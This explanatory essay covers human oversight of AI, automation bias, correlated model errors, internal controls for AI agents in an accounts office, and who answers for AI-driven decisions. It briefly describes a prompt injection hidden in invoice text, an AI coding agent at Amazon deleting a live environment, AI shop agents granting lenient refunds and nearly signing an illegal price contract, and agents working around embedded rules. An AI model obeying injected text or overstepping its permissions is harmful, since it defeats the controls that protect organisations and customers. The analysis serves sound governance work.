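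Better displays may not make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's log of its actions. The researchers built a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only review time and staff confidence would have counted the display as a success.

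Organisations often send people the cases in which the AI's confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions of this kind. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Even when they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 29 per cent of the time.

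Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received assessments from a chatbot before seeing their patients. The researchers could not reliably tell those doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so they found no sign of copying. This suggests the doctors kept to their usual practice, but does not show that they would have caught a wrong assessment.

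### When overriding the AI makes results worse

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct work. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had always followed the better AI, but they overrode it often enough to reduce that to 74 per cent. Even with perfect AI, they made mistakes in 15 per cent of cases. Collins concludes that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

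Doctors have had similar trouble using good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which AI brought a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also receive training.

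False alarms matter more as AI gets better. The next table applies the rates from *EduPanel* to 1,000 AI outputs. It assumes that whenever reviewers disagree with the AI, they replace its answer, correcting wrong answers and making right ones wrong.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 88 | 80 | 192 |
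| 5% | 50 | 22 | 95 | 123 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 99 | 105 |

On these assumptions, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time. Real reviewers might raise fewer false alarms once they learn that errors are rare. But the table shows why a reviewer's disagreement should lead to a recheck of the evidence instead of an automatic change. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that means about 103 rechecks to correct 4 errors, which would be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for meeting notes.

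None of these experiments shows people and AI together clearly beating both people alone and AI alone. Skitka's students come closest. With the aid, they got 88.7 of 100 events right, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Always obeying the aid would have got 88 right, so the students gained less than one event over the aid alone, even though they had perfectly accurate instruments with which to correct it.

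### What a real check requires

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita) examines causes of automation bias in technical design and organisations as well as in individual users. Telling people to be careful addresses only the users, and the results from Skitka's students show how little it can achieve. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch errors has to change the conditions in which they work.

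Reviewers need time to catch errors, and the finance manager who signs forty invoices in ten minutes does not have it. She also needs information that does not come from the AI, so she should see the delivery note as well as the AI's summary of it. Seeing the note may not be enough, since Skitka's students ignored accurate gauges. A stricter procedure would require her to write down the quantity and price from the original papers before the software shows its recommendation. The experts in *EduPanel*, who had ratings of their own, were hard to mislead.

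Competence also matters. Experience partly protected radiologists, and reviewers who sense that the AI's answer is wrong gain little if they cannot work out the right one. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without understanding "meaningless".

The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being penalised for it. If the payment goes out whatever the finance manager decides, her signature prevents nothing and only gives the company someone to blame. If her bonus depends on how many invoices she clears each day, checking them carefully costs her money. None of these experiments varied the penalty for delay, but the time pressure people described to Lee and colleagues suggests that it matters.

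All this uses up the time that AI was meant to save, so few organisations can do it for every output, and they have to choose where to put their reviewers. *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025) considers three options for each case: automate it, give it to a person with the AI's prediction, or give it to a person without the prediction. The third option deserves more use because a prediction can discourage people from thinking for themselves. This seems to happen even where human judgement is most needed, as on the 122 questions where the AI was unsure.

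Reviewing only the cases that AI flags is risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by also reviewing some unflagged cases in the ordinary way. When the AI flagged every error it was able to detect, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some kinds of error.

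Organisations also tend to reserve careful review for high-stakes uses, but the stakes can change after the AI has finished. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether somebody needs protection. A police force that checked summaries only when they were first written would probably have treated that one as low-risk, so the supervisor needs to see the original report.

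## Which internal controls weaken when AI does the work?

Human review was only one of the controls on the desk purchase. The office also split the work between people, limited what each could do, and kept records that a stranger could follow. In all of this, the office assumed that people would do the work.

Suppose the office now gives the accounts clerk's job to an AI agent and lets it approve invoices of up to £5,000. The supplier's invoice for £4,800 arrives by email. The agent compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, finds that only eleven desks came, and asks for a correction. When the corrected invoice for £4,400 arrives, the agent enters it in the ledger, approves it and puts the payment in the treasurer's queue. The result is correct and the process is much faster, but almost every control now works differently.

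### Segregation of duties

The clerk used to prepare each payment and the finance manager approved it, so two people read the papers. Now one agent does both jobs. The agent has no motive to invent a supplier, but an outsider can exploit the lack of a second reader through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI system in material it will read. For example, the outsider might write in white text on the invoice that the missing twelfth desk arrived separately. If the agent accepts this while preparing the payment, nobody else reads the papers before approval.

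The office could add a second agent to approve the first one's work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something similar in a small shop at its offices. Its *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an AI shopkeeper gave too many discounts, so the company added an AI "chief executive", running on the same model, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee intervened.

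Anthropic attributed these shared blind spots to the shared model. The company changed several other things in the shop during the same period, so this is a case study rather than a controlled test. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also had a person check every purchase.

### When AI checks AI

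The value of a second agent depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this:

share of errors both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that the first and second checkers miss, and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated). Suppose the preparing agent passes 10 per cent of faulty invoices and the approving agent passes 5 per cent. The preparing agent alone would let through 100 of 1,000 faulty invoices.

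| Correlation between misses | Faulty invoices that pass both agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 22 |
| 0.36 | 29 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who compared how 15 models judged true and false claims. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Mixing families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with that method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. A more accurate approver may help more than one from a different family. In the invoice example, 19 faulty payments would remain if the approver missed half as many faulty invoices and the correlation stayed at 0.36, compared with 22 if the approver came from a different family.

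Other studies also find that models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Upgrading both agents should therefore reduce the number of errors, but comparing their answers may expose a smaller proportion of those that remain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got legal questions wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

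Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and estimated how many independent opinions the panel was worth:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models judging together were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be cases on which reasonable people differ.

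Shared failure also varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of hard maths problems, but that at least one model was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model and 84.3 per cent for the majority vote. An accounts office can hold a payment if any one checker objects, rather than only if most do. This catches more errors but also delays more correct payments.

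Using a different model can improve a review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7 per cent, which still left more than two-fifths of the errors undetected. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so its ability may have mattered more than its independence.

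Letting a model check its own work is less reliable still, because models differ so much at it. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old programs and then judged whether they had changed what the programs did. They caught about 68 per cent of unintended changes overall, but one model approved all its own errors. Some reviews correctly explained how the old and new versions of the programming language differed and then approved code that ignored the difference. A model's preference for its own code may be easier to fix, since *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that it largely disappeared once the researchers made the formatting uniform. This would not correct an error that the writing and reviewing models both make.

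Even when it shares some of the agent's errors, an AI approver may do better than a tired person. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the approver cuts the faulty payments in the example from 100 to 29. A finance manager who caught 60 per cent of faults, and whose misses were unrelated to those of the two AI agents, would leave 40 on her own and about 11 alongside the AI approver. The comparison is less favourable to the AI approver when there is fraud, because a fraudster who finds one invoice that fools both agents can send many more like it.

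The best second check on the desk invoice is probably ordinary software that multiplies eleven by £400 and blocks any other total. If the software takes the quantity directly from the storekeeper's entry, a language model's misreading of the invoice cannot change that sum. The treasurer should also keep the power to release the money, so that no agent can handle a payment from start to finish.

### Authorisation and access

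The £5,000 limit worked because the finance manager had her own login and the software enforced the limit on it. If the office sets up the agent under her account to save time, the agent gets all her permissions, including those it does not need to pay invoices. The log also records its actions under her name.

Excessive permissions contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* relays a Financial Times report that one service in parts of mainland China was down for 13 hours after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

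Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It describes the interruption as extremely limited. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, was affected, and no customer enquired about it. The accounts differ on whether to blame AI, but both describe a failure of access control. Amazon's comparison with other tools is limited because a conventional tool deletes an environment when somebody tells it to, whereas Kiro reportedly chose to do so itself. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems customers use.

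An agent needs its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires. *Reimagine 2026*, an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives, recommends putting security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules" (summarised in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than £5,000 is therefore weaker than a payment system that rejects larger sums. The office also needs a daily limit on payments. A person can approve only so many invoices in an hour, but an agent could approve a hundred at £4,900 each, or £490,000, before anybody checked.

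Some of the technical groundwork for controlling AI agents is unfinished. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asks how to restrict an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to connect an agent's identity to the person who authorised it. Restricting permissions is easier in an accounts office than in most settings, because the office knows in advance which files and systems an invoice requires.

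### Change control

The accounting software rejected duplicate invoice numbers the same way every day until a programmer changed the rule, and the office could test each new version before using it. An agent's behaviour can also change when somebody edits its instructions, moves a threshold or updates a document it consults, or when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Suppose a manager tells the agent to ignore delivery differences of less than 10 per cent because suppliers are complaining. The original £4,800 bill now goes through, because one missing desk in twelve is a difference of only 8.3 per cent. Nobody has released a new version of the software, so the office does not run its usual tests.

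Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal Amazon document in March 2026 had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about them.

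Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. If so, checking AI-written code more carefully would not have prevented the incident. Amazon needed someone to keep the wiki up to date and a technical limit on how far one engineer's mistake could spread.

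The press may have misdescribed Amazon's best-known response to the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried the Financial Times report of a new sign-off rule. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to document changes and get two reviews. Amazon's statement is compatible with NDTV's account if the reset covered all changes to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. A rule covering all changes is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to establish which ones had help from AI.

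The office can manage the agent's instructions and thresholds as it manages software, with a named owner, a numbered version, a second person's approval and a way back to the previous version. It can also keep a set of test invoices, including the one for the missing desk, and run them after every change and at regular intervals in case the supplier has changed something without notice. The set has to be large enough to help distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose an update doubled the share of faulty invoices the agent missed from 5 to 10 per cent. In a set of 20 faulty invoices, it would miss about two instead of one, and that difference could easily be chance. In a set of 200, it would miss about 20 instead of 10.

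### The audit trail

With the old paperwork, a stranger could work out two years later why the office paid £4,400. The agent's log might record only that it approved invoice 1073 at 14:02, without showing why, such as whether it opened the delivery note or which version of its instructions was in force. Relins and Birks noted that a model's stated reasons often do not reflect what produced its answer, so asking the agent later does not make up for the missing record.

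A better log would store the documents the agent read, the figures it took from them, the version of the model and instructions, and the person it acted for. An auditor could then repeat the comparison without relying on the agent's explanation. One question in the NIST draft is how agents can log both "their actions and intent" in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Actions are easier to verify than intent. An office that records them properly could have a fuller trail than its staff ever left, because clerks rarely write down which pages they read.

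### Management review

The finance manager used to work from the original papers, and the financial controller looked each quarter for invoices just under the £5,000 limit. Both knew the clerk and could tell when he was rushed or out of his depth. After the change, they may see only a dashboard built from the agent's output. If the agent read "eleven" as "twelve", the dashboard shows a perfect match, and even a manager who studies it carefully will find nothing wrong.

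Managers can avoid this by personally choosing some payments to check and starting from the delivery notes. They also need information that the agent does not produce, such as supplier complaints and storeroom stock counts. If a count is one desk short, that is evidence of a bad payment even if the dashboard shows no problem.

### Supplier oversight

When the office bought accounting software, it could test the product before installing it and postpone an update it disliked. An AI agent may come from a software firm that rents its model from a second company and runs it on the computers of a third. The office has a contract only with the software firm. It may not hear when the model changes, and it might buy one agent to prepare work and another to approve it from two firms without knowing that both use the same model.

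The office can ask its AI suppliers to disclose the underlying model, give notice of changes, report incidents and allow audits. A small customer may have little power to insist. It then matters more that the office runs its own test invoices and has a procedure for paying bills by hand if the service fails.

### What Australia's financial regulator found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees, found these weaknesses when it examined a selected group of large financial companies in late 2025. It reported the results in a letter to the industry the following April (APRA, 2026). All the companies were adopting AI, and many were trialling it or already using it for work such as software engineering, sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications.

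The volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining the companies' controls over changes and releases. The companies had not yet adapted their identity and access systems to AI agents. Some staff used AI tools outside the approved controls, and many companies relied on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, even where technical restrictions could have prevented it. For example, a bank's policy might forbid staff to paste customer data into a chatbot, while a preventive control would block the attempt.

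Assurance was weak as well. APRA found that companies relied on samples and on tests at a single point in time, although a model's behaviour can change or deteriorate. If an auditor tests an agent every January and the supplier changes the model in March, the new version goes untested for ten months. Few companies had continuous monitoring that could detect such a change promptly.

Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where it involved agents, automated decisions or AI-assisted code. This undermines the three lines described earlier, because if the second and third lines cannot understand the system, only the people who run it can judge it.

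Boards were keen on AI's benefits, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management. APRA criticised their reliance on suppliers' presentations and summaries. Some companies depended on one supplier for several uses of AI. Few had convincing contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. Contracts often lacked specific terms on audit rights or model updates. Most companies accepted that existing rules on risk applied to AI, but few had put this into practice. APRA found gaps in how companies monitored AI after launch and retired it.

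APRA expects companies to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, assign an owner to each system throughout its life, and involve people in high-risk decisions. They should also have a credible fallback where AI supports critical operations. In its press release, APRA says it is not proposing new requirements at this stage, but in its letter it warns of stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement.

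The letter is better evidence than most surveys, because a supervisor can question companies closely and has no product to sell. But APRA chose the companies and wrote of "few" or "many" without giving numbers, so readers cannot tell how common each weakness was. It also did not compare the companies with how they were before AI, or report losses that the weaknesses had caused. The letter therefore supports the claim that controls were lagging behind AI adoption in large, closely supervised firms, but does not establish how much harm followed.

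### Shadow AI

All the repairs so far depend on the office knowing where it uses AI. It may not know about shadow AI, which staff use outside the organisation's approved tools and rules. If the office had kept its human clerk, he might still paste invoices into a chatbot on his phone and ask whether they match the delivery notes. He would then initial a check he had not made. The office would have no log of the chatbot's answer, no control over which version he used and no contract with the company that runs it, and the bank details on the invoices might now be on somebody else's computers.

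Surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is common. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026), published in June, covers a survey in which two-thirds of workers used AI tools their employers had not approved. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026), published in October, reports that half use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of office workers admitted to secretly using tools their employers had banned. These figures cannot show a trend, because an unapproved tool is not necessarily banned and monthly use differs from having tried a tool once. People also have reason to under-report breaking the rules.

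Most workers in the University of Melbourne survey described earlier had avoided revealing their use of AI, but some may have been using approved tools. None of these figures measures how often workers use shadow AI for work that a control depends on, such as approving a payment, which matters far more than using it to polish an email.

Senior managers may contribute to weak AI controls. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. In COSO's terms, that is a weak control environment, because the people responsible for controls are more willing to put speed ahead of them.

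Slow approval also encourages staff to go around the rules. Markovic reports that some organisations interviewed by AWS took a month to approve a two-week experiment, and that some teams stopped asking. AWS sells AI services and benefits from faster approval, but the explanation is plausible. A company that blocks public chatbots without offering an approved one may push their use onto personal phones, where it can't monitor them. Staff would find a block easier to respect if the company offered a decent tool and decided quickly on requests for others.

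### Where AI strengthens control

AI can also improve some of these controls. Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of payments because people could not read them all. Suppose the office pays 12,000 invoices a year and six are duplicates. A random sample of 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of the six. A system that tests every payment could find all six if it can recognise them.

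Ordinary software already catches exact duplicate invoices. AI could also catch less obvious ones, such as a supplier billing twice for the same desks under different invoice numbers and with slightly different descriptions. It might also flag a new bank account number or an unusual price, which the office used to rely on an experienced clerk to spot. In an office of three people, too small to separate every duty, an AI check on each payment could be a useful substitute for a second person if someone outside the payment process handles the alerts.

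Full coverage is useful only if the false alarms are manageable. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which 12 models reviewed correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, while human reviewers in most of the experiments described earlier missed a far larger share of errors. But the models also rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct designs. At those rates, a check on 12,000 mostly correct invoices would stop between about 240 and 7,080 good payments a year, which would take between 40 and 1,180 hours to clear at ten minutes each. The rates for invoices may differ, so the office would have to measure its own false alarm rate before relying on such a check.

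Testing every transaction also cannot correct false records. A check of all 12,000 invoices would still pass the one for twelve desks if the storekeeper had signed for them without counting.

Finding more errors helps only if somebody fixes them. The companies APRA examined were using AI to find security weaknesses in their own systems, but they struggled to repair them as fast as they found them.

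## Who answers for a decision that AI made or shaped?

If the accounts office's AI agent pays for a desk that never arrived, somebody has to explain the payment to the board. The obvious person is the finance manager, whose name is on the process. But she never saw the invoice and heard about the payment only after the money had gone, so she can hardly give the account that Bovens's definition requires.

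Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, makes a general argument out of this difficulty. It has two premises:

1. To answer for a decision, a person must have understood it and been able to choose otherwise.
2. When an organisation delegates a decision to AI, the people it names as responsible have done neither.

If both are true, those people can describe what the system did but cannot answer for it. Shabad's proposed test is whether a senior leader could, without documents or preparation, defend the reasoning behind an important decision made three years ago.

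Shabad's main example is Danske Bank, whose directors could not answer many of the Danish regulator's questions during a money-laundering scandal in 2018. The scandal was not about AI, and the regulator attributed the directors' difficulty to poor documentation. The case therefore supports keeping better records at least as strongly as it supports having people make the decisions. Few managers could pass the test even for decisions they made alone.

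The first premise is also too strict. It can be fair for the head of a benefits agency to lose her job over letters she never read, if she chose how the agency wrote them. She needs to have understood and controlled that process, but not every letter. It is harder to say whether anyone has that much control over an AI system.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Normally a machine's manual describes how it will behave, and an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who lights a candle is responsible if it sets fire to the curtains, but the maker is responsible if it explodes.

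This division fails when a machine keeps learning after its sale, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's method works well in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and called this the responsibility gap.

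He considered having an expert verify every output, but rejected the idea for his example, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. An organisation that buys AI because it is short of skilled staff has a similar problem.

But an organisation that cannot predict a particular error may still have some control over the risk. The lift's manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes leave people waiting and could have programmed a maximum wait of five minutes. Matthias thought statistics did not solve the problem, because a good average does not rule out a particular failure. Yet a bank that uses a model knowing that it wrongly refuses about 2 per cent of applicants has chosen to accept those refusals, even if it cannot tell who will be affected. Matthias allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer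 might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The responsibility gap therefore applies much more clearly to blame for a single error than to blame for the decision to use a system that makes such errors.

### The moral crumple zone

People often blame somebody whether or not that person had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame.

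One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the substitute reading was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

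Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who seldom flew by hand failed to regain control. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software does most of the flying.

The operators in both cases did make serious mistakes. Elish studied public blame, mainly in the American press, not legal liability. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

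The contrast suggests that people are most likely to blame someone who seemed able to intervene. An "override" button makes a reviewer look responsible even if she lacked the time and evidence to use it well. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer quoted in Willison (2026), expects companies to employ some people as "meat shields" who are accountable for the AI systems they supervise.

### The accountability sink

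An organisation can also be arranged so that nobody can be blamed. Davies calls such an arrangement an accountability sink in *The Unaccountability Machine*. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel company where a distant executive cuts the cleaning staff. A guest arrives and no room is ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but cannot bring back the cleaners, and the guest has no way to reach the executive.

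In Davies's definition, an accountability sink stops the experience of the people affected from changing how the system works. His "fundamental law of accountability" is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that law, a clerk who cannot change a decision cannot be accountable for it.

Davies writes in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)* that managers build some accountability sinks to protect themselves, but others arise when organisations make decisions on a large scale. A bank could create one by accident if it gave its call centre a script and no power to reopen a case.

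Some accountability sinks may be useful. In a discussion titled *Accountability sinks*, a reader compares them to insurance, because people who are safe from punishment are more willing to make decisions. The comparison holds only if someone who can change the process still learns about the errors.

### One refused loan

An invented case shows how all this can happen at once. An electrician asks her bank for a £12,000 loan to replace her van. An AI system that the bank bought from a vendor recommends refusal because her statements show that her income halved in the spring. Her income fell because she had broken her wrist, and it has been back to normal since June. The case officer has four minutes for each application and accepts the recommendation.

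| | Could explain the refusal? | Could change it? | What does a wrong refusal cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Only how the system works in general | Could change the system, but not her loan | Very little |
| Model owner at the bank | The cut-off and test results, and her case if the logs are good | Could change the rules for later applicants | Nothing that shows in the bank's figures |
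| Case officer | Only by repeating the AI's summary | Yes, with enough time and authority | Nothing, unless she complains |
| Executive | Why the bank uses the system | Yes, but has never heard of her | A penalty, if a regulator finds a pattern |

The vendor carries the least risk when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) describes a "warranty problem" in which suppliers refuse to guarantee how their models will perform, leaving the customer with the legal and operational risk. A bank, for example, can end up carrying the risk of a model it cannot inspect.

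The executive has the most power but the least information. The model owner sees which borrowers default but never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a system that turns away good customers can look excellent because defaults fall. If the case officer overrules the AI's refusal and the electrician defaults, the file shows his mistake, whereas a wrong refusal looks prudent.

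The electrician suffers almost all the harm from the refusal, and only she knows about the wrist. If she rings the bank, she may reach someone who can only read out "insufficient income", which is an accountability sink. If a newspaper later finds hundreds of similar refusals, the case officer may become the crumple zone because he approved them.

The bank could fix much of this by giving complaint handlers the authority to reopen files and requiring them to tell the model owner what they find. The owner could then search for other applicants whose income had temporarily fallen. The bank could also lend to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off and see how many repay.

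These repairs cost much more than the call-centre script. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that one more AI decision may cost very little, while each disputed decision needs individual attention. If the bank refuses 20,000 applications a month, 5 per cent of those applicants ask why, and a proper answer takes two hours, the bank needs 2,000 hours of work a month, or about 13 full-time staff.

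### Where responsibility has landed

The main reply to Shabad is that an organisation can be liable even if nobody understood the decision. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

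In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Although Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, the tribunal found it liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

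The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts, but its simple reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere. It also has limits as nobody had to explain why the chatbot was wrong, and Moffatt won 15 months after first asking for the refund. A passenger who gave up sooner would have cost the airline nothing.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte's report cited academic papers that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte repaid more than A$97,000, roughly 22 per cent of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The department said the substance of the review still stood.

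The firm's internal checks had not exposed the errors. A welfare academic noticed them and told a journalist, whose enquiry appears in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had used AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. An organisation might well exempt such finishing work from careful review.

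Deloitte gave two different explanations. In its September letter, it said that trained staff had reviewed the AI output but missed some errors. In an October apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm needs a better review process if staff reviewed the output and missed errors, but if they skipped the review, it needs to find out why. The refund did not establish which explanation was true.

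Courts can also hold the individual professional responsible. In 2026 lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, were found to have filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. American lawyers vouch for the filings they sign, whatever tool drafted them, so the case shows that even a clear personal duty does not guarantee checking. One firm's failure does not prove that human oversight of AI is already a fiction, as Futurium's opinion post *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* claims. The lawyers are also a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because they had the skill and authority to look up each case.

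### What liability leaves unsolved

In all three cases an outsider could prove the error by checking a policy page or a library catalogue, but the electrician has no such record to check. The bank may have assessed her badly without breaking any law, and she cannot challenge reasoning she has never seen. Compensation also comes too late for some mistakes. Medsker and Virmani (2026) mention AI agents that delete databases and advise patients, and nobody can simply take back a wrong output in those situations.

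Someone still has to explain the error and correct it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) observes that a reviewer can remain formally responsible for a judgement they cannot explain or defend. It recommends giving people ways to disclose AI assistance without immediate punishment. If the bank disciplines the first case officer who admits relying on a summary, the others will learn not to admit it.

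*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, warns that when nobody clearly owns AI-assisted work, teams learn to avoid blame instead of learning from failures. An organisation needs to decide who must investigate and fix an error separately from whether anyone deserves punishment for it.

### Naming people in advance

Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* advises companies to decide before launch what an AI agent may do, when a person must approve its actions and who owns the process. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025) recommends named roles over committees. Separate people might own the business outcome, the model's risks, the quality of the data and the response to incidents, and somebody must have the power to pause the system. In the loan example, naming a person is useful only if that person can pause the system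 and hears about complaints.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires financial firms to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. It found that he had not done enough to ensure the bank managed its supplier properly.

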